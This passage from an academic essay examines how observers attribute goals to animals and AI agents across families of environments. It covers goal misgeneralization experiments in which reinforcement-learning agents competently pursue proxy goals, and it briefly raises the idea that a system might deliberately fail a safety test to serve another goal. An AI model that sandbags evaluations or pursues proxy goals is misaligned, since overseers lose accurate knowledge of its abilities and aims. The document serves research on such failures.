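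Zadeh accepted that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Abel, Barreto and colleagues later used this remark in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) to argue that agency depends on a frame of reference. Zadeh's definition is close to the one with F, H and e, but he fixes the goal and asks whether the system copes across the family, whereas an observer attributing goals fixes the system and asks which goals it would count as achieving across the family.

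The standard of performance differs too. *Reconciling White-Box and Black-Box Perspectives on Behavioral Self-adaptation* (Bruni, Corradini and colleagues, 2015) gives a later version from software engineering, with the example of a rescue robot that can lift 20 kg and has to carry an 80 kg victim to safety. The robot fails on Earth, so it doesn't count as adaptive to that situation, though it would succeed on the moon. A rescue service would want to know this, but the failure is little evidence about the robot's goal because the robot, like the mouse that couldn't get past the wall, was physically unable to succeed.

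Bruni and colleagues let designers pair different environments with different goals, so a conditional goal like the mouse's would be an ordinary requirement. They also rank systems by adaptivity, and the ranking depends on the family of environments. For example, a robot on tracks can cross a marsh but may not manage stairs, while a robot on two legs can climb stairs but may not cross a marsh. In that case, the tracked robot is more adaptive if the family contains only marshes, the legged robot is more adaptive if it contains only stairs, and neither is more adaptive if it contains both.

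Gaines (1969), in *Adaptive Control Theory*, describes adaptivity as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the controller's purpose. He says the designer or observer assigns this purpose "arbitrarily". He still considers the concept useful, because once people agree on a point of view, they can use well-defined procedures to test how adaptive a controller is. He blames much of the early controversy on engineers who each assumed their own unstated choices were the obvious ones.

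His best example compares a person tracking a moving target by hand with a simple servo, a device that pushes in whichever direction reduces an error. Both can follow the target. If someone reverses the sign of the input, so that an error to the left looks like an error to the right, the servo's corrections make the error worse and it starts to oscillate. The person notices and reverses their own output in less than half a second. This is the crossed-wires test from the tic-tac-toe example, and it distinguishes the two systems, which testing them on a range of moving targets may not do.

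Gaines explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of adaptive controller. An *open-loop* adaptive controller chooses a control policy based on its estimate of the situation and never checks whether the policy worked. A *closed-loop* adaptive controller also measures how well its policies have performed and changes them if necessary. The servo constantly responds to an error signal, but it is only open-loop adaptive in this sense because it cannot detect that its rule for responding is now wrong.

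Unlike the mouse, whose policy was fixed, the person in this example learns during the test, and learning one task may make them worse at another. Gaines calls a controller *potentially adaptive* to a set of tasks if, given any one of them repeatedly, it eventually performs that task satisfactorily every time. A shoe is potentially adaptive to many feet, but once it has molded to one foot it may no longer fit another. A controller is *compatibly adaptive* if it remains potentially adaptive to the whole set after any sequence of tasks from that set.

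As with attributed goals, a controller has potential adaptivity for two sets of tasks combined exactly when it has it for each set. This rule fails for compatible adaptivity, because a controller might cope with any sequence of tasks from either set alone but lose the ability to adapt when the two sets are mixed. The rule for combining families therefore works only if the system starts every test in the same condition. A tester can ensure this for software by restarting a saved copy, but the first test may change an animal before it takes the second.

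Good performance in two situations also does not show whether a system adjusted to each or had one policy that suited both. Gaines reports a 1959 proposal to distinguish these cases by using two tasks that no controller could be adapted to at the same time. A system that masters one and then the other must have changed its policy in between.

### Two tests for a rat

Okasha explains that "goal-directed" has a narrower meaning in research on animal behavior, where it describes behavior that results from a mental representation of a goal. A hungry rat might press a lever because it wants a food pellet and expects pressing to produce one. Or the sight of the lever might have come to trigger pressing, with no thought of the pellet. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as pressing keeps producing good pellets.

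*Outcome devaluation* changes how much the rat wants the pellets. After training, usually with the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive by following them with a drug that causes nausea or by letting the rat eat its fill. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer produces pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should press less from the start of the test than a rat whose pellets are still good.

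*Contingency degradation* keeps the pellets the same and changes the effect of pressing. Suppose that a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in each second when it presses the lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets so that the chance is 5% whether or not the rat presses, and pressing no longer gains it anything. If the rat was pressing because presses produced pellets, it should slow down. Free food can also distract a rat from the lever, so careful experiments use two actions that earn different foods and give away only one of the foods. The action that used to earn that food should then decline more than the other.

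Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these ideas into two criteria for goal-directed action in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). The action must depend both on a belief about what it causes and on a desire for that result. Contingency tests assess the belief, and devaluation tests assess the desire.

The belief criterion can exclude behavior that looks goal-directed. In *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass* (1986), Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where the food dish moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so running toward the food drove it away and running away would have brought it closer. The chicks mostly kept chasing the dish. Like Gaines's servo, they didn't reverse their response when its effect was reversed. One could conclude that chicks' approach to food doesn't depend on a belief that it will get them there, or that they do have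 this belief but can't give it up in a runway unlike anything they have encountered before.

Christopher Adams showed that the amount of training can change the result of the devaluation test. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), he trained some rats for 100 rewarded lever presses and others for 500, then paired the sugar pellets they had earned with nausea for some rats in each group. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats trained for 100 presses but made no detectable difference in those trained for 500. Psychologists usually describe this as a goal-directed action turning into a habit.

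The effect is less dependable than its place in textbooks suggests. In *Instrumental Responding Remains Sensitive to Reinforcer Devaluation After Extensive Training*, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) found the opposite in rats that had learned several actions for different rewards. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed in five experiments to produce habits in people through extensive training. The number of rewarded presses isn't enough to determine when an action stops being goal-directed. The species, the choice of actions and the training schedule may all matter.

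The two tests can also give different results for the same animals. Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine (2000), in *The Role of the Hippocampus in Instrumental Conditioning*, studied rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of, so they passed the devaluation test. But under contingency degradation, they did not selectively reduce the action that no longer affected whether its food arrived. This may be because devaluation tests what an animal has already learned about its actions, while contingency degradation requires it to learn that something has changed. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, these rats were not acting in a goal-directed way, even though they seemed to know which food each action would bring.

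The reason for using exactly these two tests is a theory that goal-directed action comes from a belief and a desire inside the animal. If so, it makes sense to change what each is about and see whether the action changes. This is a better reason than most observers have for their choice of shifts. But the theory does not settle whether to use nausea or a full stomach, how long to give the animal to notice that its presses no longer matter, or what to conclude when it passes only one test.

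Heyes and Dickinson's tests also classify some systems differently from Nagel's. A simple homing torpedo has no desire that an experimenter could devalue, and it would turn away from the ship if someone reversed the connections to its rudder. One of Adams's rats after 500 rewarded presses would presumably still reach the lever from any corner of the cage and return to it after a push. Nagel's tests would probably count both the torpedo and the rat as goal-directed, while Heyes and Dickinson's would count neither.

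## Families that are too narrow

A rat that presses a lever out of habit acts just like a rat that wants the pellet, as long as the pellets stay good. An observer who never spoils the pellets will attribute the same goal to both rats. Someone testing an AI system can make the same mistake if the shift family includes no environment where the possible explanations predict different behavior.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example from a small grid level called DistShift. The agent has to reach a goal square without stepping in lava. During training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. The trained policy solved this level, but it had not learned to reach the goal in general. To show this by testing, the experimenter needs levels with the goal and the lava in other places. (The policy was a decision tree, so a person could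 also look for such a shortcut by reading its rules.)

Someone who saw only the original level could make two mistakes. They could credit a goal to a system that only follows a fixed routine, such as a memorized series of moves. Or they could credit the wrong goal to a system that does pursue one, for example by saying that an agent is trying to reach the goal square when it is really heading for the top-right corner. When something changes, a routine usually stops working, but an agent with the wrong goal stays competent and may end up somewhere nobody wanted it to go.

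### A mouse that always turns right

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much it helps to assume that a system has a goal when predicting what it will do. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left half the time and on its right half the time. The mouse sees the cheese and moves left or right. The candidate goal gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has four steps:

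1. Work out how well a mouse could do at this goal, from always missing the cheese to always getting it.
2. For each of these success rates, take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The resulting model assumes nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese. Here, the most random policy heads for the cheese with a fixed probability p, whichever side it is on.
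3. Find the p that best predicts the mouse's moves. The measure of accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each move.
4. Subtract the same average for a coin flip, which is ln ½, or −0.69.

If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has p = 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best model has p = 1, so the average logarithm is 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two moves.

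If the cheese is on the right in a share q of runs, a mouse that always turns right and never looks at the cheese gets it in that same share, and the best model has p = q. The score is therefore 0.69 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Although the mouse always follows the same rule, its score is 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, 0.37 if it is there 90% of the time, and 0 if it is there 50% of the time.

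When the cheese is always on the right, this mouse gets the same score as one that perfectly tracks cheese. As with average regret, a few runs that distinguish the two mice make little difference. If the cheese is on the left in one run out of a hundred, the score is still 0.64.

The score also rises again if the cheese is usually on the left. When the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the score is back to 0.37, because a mouse that reliably misses the cheese is as predictable as one that reliably gets it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and mention a fix, which is to make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. With the fix, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 when the cheese is always on the right and −0.69 when it is always on the left.

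They also say that the measure describes behavior only "on distribution" and that a distribution shift can change the score. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they take different first steps and so spend the rest of their time in different places. They suggest that "true" goals might predict behavior well across many shifts, while spurious goals predict it only on a particular distribution, perhaps because they correlate with a true one. They leave this to future work.

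By that standard, "cheese" is a spurious goal for the always-right mouse. "Be on the right" does better, since it scores 0.69 wherever the cheese is. But in a world with only one move, ending up on the right is the same as turning right, so this goal only restates the policy. The same researchers warn that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is flexible enough. To find out whether the mouse wants to be on the right or merely turns right, we would need a larger grid with an obstacle in the way.

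Judging a system in a single environment can also make its goal look too specific. MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. Its score for the actual goal fell as the target grew, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. But when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest target squares, so its goal appeared to be reaching only those. From another starting point, different squares might have been nearest, and the narrower goal would have fit less well.

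### Telling a routine from a goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate systems that have the wrong goal from systems that have only a routine. They compared two explanations of a path through a 20-by-20 grid: it was produced either by an *agent* heading for some square, with occasional random moves, or by a *device* that responds in a fixed way to the kind of cell in front of it. They count a system as misgeneralizing its goal if it gets little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation still makes its path more probable than the device explanation does.

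They tried this on paths they generated by rule to imitate different systems, not on trained networks. One set of paths went straight to the goal's old position, ignoring its new one. The method gave these a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. Another set imitated a system that had memorized the route from one starting point. It moved at random when placed somewhere else, and followed the memorized route only if it ran into it. The method gave these paths a probability of only 0.07.

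This worked because the starting point had moved. From its usual start, the memorizing system would follow the same shortest path as an agent, so a method that uses only paths could not distinguish the two. The table shows what three kinds of system do under each change.

| System | Nothing moved | Start moved | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorized one route | Reaches the goal | Gets lost | Goes to the old position |
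| Seeks the old position | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Goes to the old position |
| Seeks the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |

A tester needs to try both changes, moving the start and moving the goal, to tell all three systems apart. Moving only the start reveals which system memorized a route but doesn't distinguish the two that pursue something. Moving only the goal reveals that two systems fail but not which is which.

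Changing the starting position doesn't always reveal that a system is following a fixed routine. The earlier mouse that goes up and then right reaches the corner from every cell of the open grid, and it fails only when a wall blocks its path.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on modified video games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. Training generally used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. The levels varied so much that the networks had to learn to run, jump and find their way through mazes. The researchers consider such variety a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since a network trained with too little of it tends to memorize actions instead.

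The first experiment used CoinRun, the game that Armstrong and colleagues later used in the same way. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. Afterwards, it was in random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the training levels. A share of 2% was enough to make the agents go for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. They then calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this. So these agents may not have been completely indifferent to the coin, although avoiding obstacles might also explain the gap, as Armstrong and colleagues suggested about their own CoinRun agent.

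In the maze experiments, the goal was cheese instead of a coin, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Making the region larger helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is more surprising than the CoinRun result, because "go to the corner" was no longer a perfect strategy in training.

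In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the color or the shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, not counting runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward was correct, but the agent could earn it by pursuing either the color or the shape.

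The last experiment used keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while collecting a key earned nothing. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

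The result of the color-and-shape test seems to depend on details of the setup. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. They tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. Shape tended to guide these agents' choices more than color did, the reverse of the yellow gem result.

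Their agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these pairs, although training had not required consistent choices between objects. Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training could survive a second stage with a different target. Two agents that finish training on the same object can therefore prefer different objects outside training.

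### A guarantee within a space of levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about when training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy goal. Theorem 1 covers ordinary training, which aims for a high average score over a fixed distribution of levels. The theorem applies when training stops within ε of the best possible average and scores under both the true goal and the proxy goal lie between 0 and 1. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and, as before, a share β of the deployment levels. If α is no larger than ε, some policy scores within ε of the best training average, is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best score for the true goal there.

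The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In the other training levels it can lose at most 1 each, which lowers the average by at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. With α and ε at 0.01, β at 0.99 and C at 0.5, the policy could be within 0.01 of perfect in training and more than 0.495 short of perfect in deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, and a network may not learn it.

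Theorem 2 covers training for *minimax expected regret*, where the aim is a policy that keeps regret low even when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as high as possible. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible will also be within ε of the best possible score in deployment. If the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of levels.

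This is the condition in the definition of an attributed goal, with the whole space of levels as the shift family and ε as the tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best score on every possible mixture of levels must be one of these minimax policies. The result is weaker if the policy can't see everything about the level, because it then has to allow for some regret that no policy could avoid. For example, two levels might look alike but require opposite moves, so no policy does well in both.

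Theorem 2 covers only shifts within the specified space of levels. In the researchers' version of the cheese maze, a level consists of the walls on a 13-by-13 grid, a starting position and a cheese position, so the theorem does not cover a maze with two pieces of cheese or one where the controls work backwards. If the designer had included only levels with the cheese in the corner, a mouse that always sought the corner would have zero regret in all of them and would satisfy the theorem. The researchers also assume that the reward correctly reflects the true goal in the distinguishing levels, which may be hard to ensure in situations the designer hardly thought about.

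### How many distinguishing levels were enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modeled on Langosco's mazes and keys. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0 and 100% for comparison. After training, they tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share was enough for *domain randomization*, the ordinary method of drawing levels at random from a fixed distribution.

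| Grid world | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they could reach the corner or the dish, or gather keys. The researchers therefore had good reason to say that the agents had the wrong goal, not just poor skills.

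Methods based on regret did better. They keep a collection of levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and train on those more often. In "cheese in the corner", all of these methods led to correct behavior when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced one also makes small edits to levels in its collection. When given the exact best score for each level, it was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. Without the exact scores, it did worse than domain randomization in "keys and chests". It had to estimate the best score from what agents had achieved so far, and they rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests.

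The method has to select mazes for high regret, not just low scores. In most "cheese in the corner" runs, an adversary that selected for low scores instead filled about 80% of its collection with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. The agents did not become competent even in ordinary levels.

The percentages in the table depend on how the observations are encoded and how long the agents train, so they aren't general thresholds. In "cheese on a dish", the agent's observations encoded the dish six times and the cheese only once, which was meant to make the dish a more attractive proxy. With one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, but with smaller shares even 1.5 billion steps weren't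 enough.

The editing method also depended on which edits the researchers allowed. In the main experiments, edits could move walls but not the cheese, so the method couldn't produce distinguishing levels from a training distribution that had none. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, the method could find distinguishing levels by itself, and the agents learned to pursue the cheese even though the original distribution had no such levels.

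An agent can also pass many distinguishing tests and fail others of the same kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze. Some trained policies had "blind spots", positions where they failed to get the cheese. A tester who tried only a handful of positions could easily have missed these and concluded that the agent pursued cheese wherever it was.

### "Just add more environments"

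Adding more environments can help prevent these mistakes, but which features vary across the environments matters more than how many there are. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had trained on a huge variety of levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels made a big difference.

An agent's behavior on new tests can also fit several goals. Levels with randomly placed coins showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't simply pursuing coins, but "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit what it did. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right". But the agent always starts on the left, so "get away from the start" fits too, and ruling that out would require another kind of level.

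This problem never goes away completely. If a goal fits a system's behavior in a finite set of test environments and another environment is possible, one can write a rival goal that agrees with the original in every tested environment but requires something else in the new one. The tests can't distinguish between the two goals. For example, suppose that a mouse on the 5-by-5 grid goes straight to the cheese and stays there in ten levels, each with the cheese in a different cell outside the top-right corner. That leaves 14 other cells outside the corner where the cheese could be. A conditional goal can require either the cheese or the corner in each of these untested levels, so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, goals of this kind fit the mouse's behavior equally well, and only one of them is to get the cheese every time.

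Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result about training. If two goals have the same optimal policies on every training distribution but diverge substantially on some other distribution, a capable agent trained on one goal can pursue the other everywhere and still do perfectly in training. If all we know about a training method is that it produces capable agents that do perfectly in training, we can't rule out that it will produce an agent like this. Adding more training distributions helps only if the two goals have different optimal policies on at least one of them.

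On the small grid, a tester could try all 24 cells outside the corner, which would rule out all of these goals except "cheese". But a 13-by-13 maze has more than 10⁵⁰ possible arrangements of walls, not counting the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Nobody can test all of those, and even a complete test would cover only what the designer thought to vary. The useless keys that attracted Arghal and colleagues' language-model agent were a new kind of object, which rotating the original grids would not have produced.

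Most of the 16,384 goals are absurd, and few people would expect a network to learn one that switches from cheese to corner in seven arbitrary cells. The consistent preferences that Brown and Young found suggest that trained agents often extend their goals in regular ways. But this is an assumption about what networks tend to learn, and tests in a finite set of environments can't establish it by themselves. The assumption also doesn't help much in choosing between equally natural goals, such as color and shape, for which two sets of experiments had opposite results.

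A tester can at least say which rival goals the chosen environments rule out. After the CoinRun experiments, a tester can reasonably say that the agent prefers going right to stopping at the end wall, at least in levels like those tested. The agent's 114 passes through the wall are not enough to support saying that its goal is to move right without mentioning the alternatives or the levels.

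## Families that are too broad

Adding environments can reveal what a narrow family hides, but every system eventually fails in one of them. Arghal and colleagues tested their language-model agent on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with layouts ranging from no walls to a full maze. As the grids got larger and the walls denser, a smaller share of the agent's moves were optimal. Nobody would conclude from this that the agent had a different goal in a large maze. But a tester who requires low regret in every environment and keeps enlarging the maze will eventually have to stop attributing the goal.

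### The erosion argument

Taken to its limit, this becomes an argument that nothing has a goal:

1. For any finite system and any substantive goal, there is an environment in which the system does badly at the goal although another policy would do well.
2. If a shift family includes that environment, an observer can't attribute the goal to the system for that family.
3. An unrestricted family includes every environment.
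4. So no finite system, humans included, has a substantive goal for an unrestricted family.

"Substantive" rules out trivial goals such as constant reward. The second premise follows from the requirement of low regret in every environment, and the third is just the definition of "unrestricted". The argument therefore depends on the first premise.

That premise is easy to believe about people. Someone who wants to walk home may fail because the city has too many turns to remember, or because a drug makes left feel like right, even though some sequence of steps would have brought them home in either case.

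The premise holds even if the system isn't finite. Suppose a mouse faces two closed doors, with cheese behind one, a trapdoor behind the other and no sign of which is which. If it opens the left door, it has a regret of 1 in the level with the cheese on the right, because "always open the right door" would have succeeded there. If it opens the right door, it has a regret of 1 in the other level. A perfect reasoner with unlimited memory would face the same problem. Tossing a coin gives a regret of ½ in both levels, which is still too high for any sensible tolerance.

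The same trick works against most goals if the system has a choice and the environment can determine what each option leads to. It fails for a stone only because a stone has no options. No policy available to the stone does better than any other, so it has zero regret for every goal.

### Averaging over every environment

Rejecting the second premise and using average regret doesn't avoid the argument's conclusion if the family contains every environment. Averaging makes a single failure matter little, but as many environments in such a family punish a policy as reward it.

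David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known result of this kind in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered algorithms that search a finite set of options for one with a high score, trying a new option each time. If every possible assignment of scores to options gets equal weight, all these algorithms do equally well on average, including one designed to move away from high scores.

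Suppose each of three options scores either 0 or 1, which allows eight assignments of scores. After an algorithm has tried two options, exactly two assignments fit the results. The third option scores 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the results give no information about its score.

An example shows what this means for goals. A mouse gets one of two cues, a light or a buzzer, equally often. It then opens the left or the right door, one of which has cheese behind it. Usually the cheese is on the left after the light and on the right after the buzzer, but there are three other possible ways to connect the cues to the cheese. The table shows how often each policy gets the cheese.

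| Policy | Light left, buzzer right | Light right, buzzer left | Always left | Always right | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the usual cue | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always open left | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always open right | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, a mouse that follows the cue does no better than one that ignores it. With a weight of 0.7 on the usual arrangement, the cue-follower scores 0.8 and a mouse that does the opposite scores 0.2. Under each arrangement, some policy scores 1, so the cue-follower's average regret is 0.2. An observer with a tolerance of 0.25 would therefore attribute the goal "cheese" only to the cue-follower.

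Judging policies by their worst case instead has the odd result that a coin-tossing mouse counts as the best cheese-seeker. Its regret never exceeds ½, while each of the four policies has a regret of 1 under one of the arrangements.

The scores depend on the weights, and equal weights aren't neutral. Suppose an observer lists the usual arrangement twice, once with red doors and once with blue. With equal weight on the five entries, the cue-follower now scores 0.6 and its opposite 0.4, even though the mice haven't changed. The observer could instead weight environments by their simplicity, but results by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter limit what this can settle.

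If the arrangement stays the same from one trial to the next, a mouse that learns from experience can discover it and then do better than 0.5, whichever of the four it is. But an unrestricted family also includes every way the arrangement could change between trials. If all of these count equally, past trials are no help in predicting the next one, and the average returns to 0.5. Human learning has the same limit. The averaging argument threatens human goals only if we give a great deal of weight to worlds where experience is no guide, which seems like a good reason not to give them that much weight.

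### Attributing goals by degree

Another response is that systems pursue goals more or less robustly, so an observer should report how much of a family of shifts a goal survives. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes such a spectrum. "Sphex-ish" systems, at one end, appear to pursue a goal because they follow brittle rules of thumb, which stop working after a small change in their inputs. (The name comes from *Sphex*, a digger wasp that, in a much-repeated story, inspects its burrow again every time an experimenter moves its prey.) Systems at the other end adjust to new circumstances in ways that keep promoting the goal.

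Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in the middle. A person can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first try, but may also take a cookie from a jar without having decided to. He also points out that brittleness can be useful. A trader with good instincts about bonds may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency markets. So whatever makes a system do well inside some range can also make it fail outside that range, just as following cues helps the cue-follower until someone swaps them.

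Treating goals as a matter of degree makes the erosion argument less alarming, because a system that fails somewhere can still have a goal to some degree, but an observer still has to choose a family. If the degree is the share of arrangements in which a mouse has low regret, all four policies in the table get 25%, since each succeeds fully in exactly one arrangement. With the unequal weights, the cue-follower gets 70% and the others get 10% each. An observer could instead list the changes under which a goal attribution still holds and those under which it fails. Such a list is more informative than a percentage, but it can't cover an unrestricted family.

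A more deflationary option is to call a system goal-directed only in the sense that it does well on its training distribution, and to predict nothing about other situations. Carlsmith imagines someone taking this position about a trained model: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." The erosion argument has no force against such a weak claim, but the claim also doesn't help predict behavior in new cases, which was the main reason to attribute goals.

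### Setting aside failures of ability

An observer could also exclude failures that come from inability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that earns reward by visiting colored spheres in the right order. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to follow it.

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed the bot and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. Shah and colleagues call only the second case goal misgeneralization, because the agent could still find its way around but used this ability to follow the bot.

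To draw this line in general, they need a definition of ability. They provisionally call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there, for example with a better prompt or a little extra training, much faster than teaching it from scratch. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting but behave consistently with some other goal.

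This definition excuses fewer failures than one might expect. A little extra training might well have taught the sphere agent to cope with an upside-down view. If so, the agent was already capable by this definition, and its failure would still count against the intended goal. It also isn't always clear that tuning reveals an existing ability, because extra training changes the system and may give it the goal along with the skill.

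The measure from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which came up earlier, also sets aside failures of ability. Its formula is:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the model's abilities − random score)

Suppose that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and a builder who made full use of the model's skill at measuring would average 18 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 2/3. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

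The researchers tested each skill on its own to estimate the equivalent of the 18 cm. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A model could take any number of measurements. The researchers recorded its errors when its only task was to estimate a height, then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder who made errors like these and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

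They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

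Another task shows how a model can score well on the measure even when it performs imperfectly in a difficult environment. The models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with text from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as they had when building was the whole task.

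### The circle between goals and abilities

An observer's choice of which behavior to excuse as inability can depend on the goal they have already attributed, and the right excuse can protect that attribution. Under policy two, from the earlier grid, the mouse goes to the cheese if it is within two steps and to the corner otherwise. An observer who thinks the mouse wants cheese can say that it cannot smell cheese any farther away, while one who thinks it has the conditional goal can say that it smells the cheese but prefers the corner.

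Excusing every limit on a system's abilities makes the measure useless. The best possible score depends on which policies the observer counts as within those abilities. If these include every policy, even a memory limit counts as a lack of goal-directedness, and the observer can end up attributing no goals to the system. If they include only the system's own policy, the best possible score is the actual score. The system is then fully goal-directed at every task where its score differs from that of random behavior, so the observer attributes far too many goals to it.

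The blocks experiment has a mild version of the problem. The researchers tested how well the models could measure by giving them a measuring task, which works only if the models made an effort at it. A model that made equally little effort in both tasks would score 1. The researchers acknowledge that they assume small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. In support, they point out that the models did worse at the larger tasks and that longer conversations didn't fully explain this when they checked the Gemini models. This is good evidence that the models held something back in the larger tasks, but it can't show that they made a full effort in the small ones, so their scores may be too high.

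Other goals can interfere too. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish tasks promptly, and taking thirty measurements of a block conflicts with both. Arghal and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility, that a system might deliberately fail a safety test because failing serves some other goal. An observer who mistook this failure for inability would excuse the behavior that mattered most.

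An experimenter can widen the circle, though. To find out whether the mouse can smell distant cheese, she could make it thirsty and give it water for turning right when there is cheese far away and left when there isn't. If the mouse learns to do this, it can smell the cheese. The test assumes that a thirsty mouse wants water, which other experiments can check, but it assumes nothing about whether the mouse wants cheese. Attributions that support one another in this way can each still turn out to be wrong, which seems enough to avoid vicious circularity, at least for animals whose other wants we know something about.

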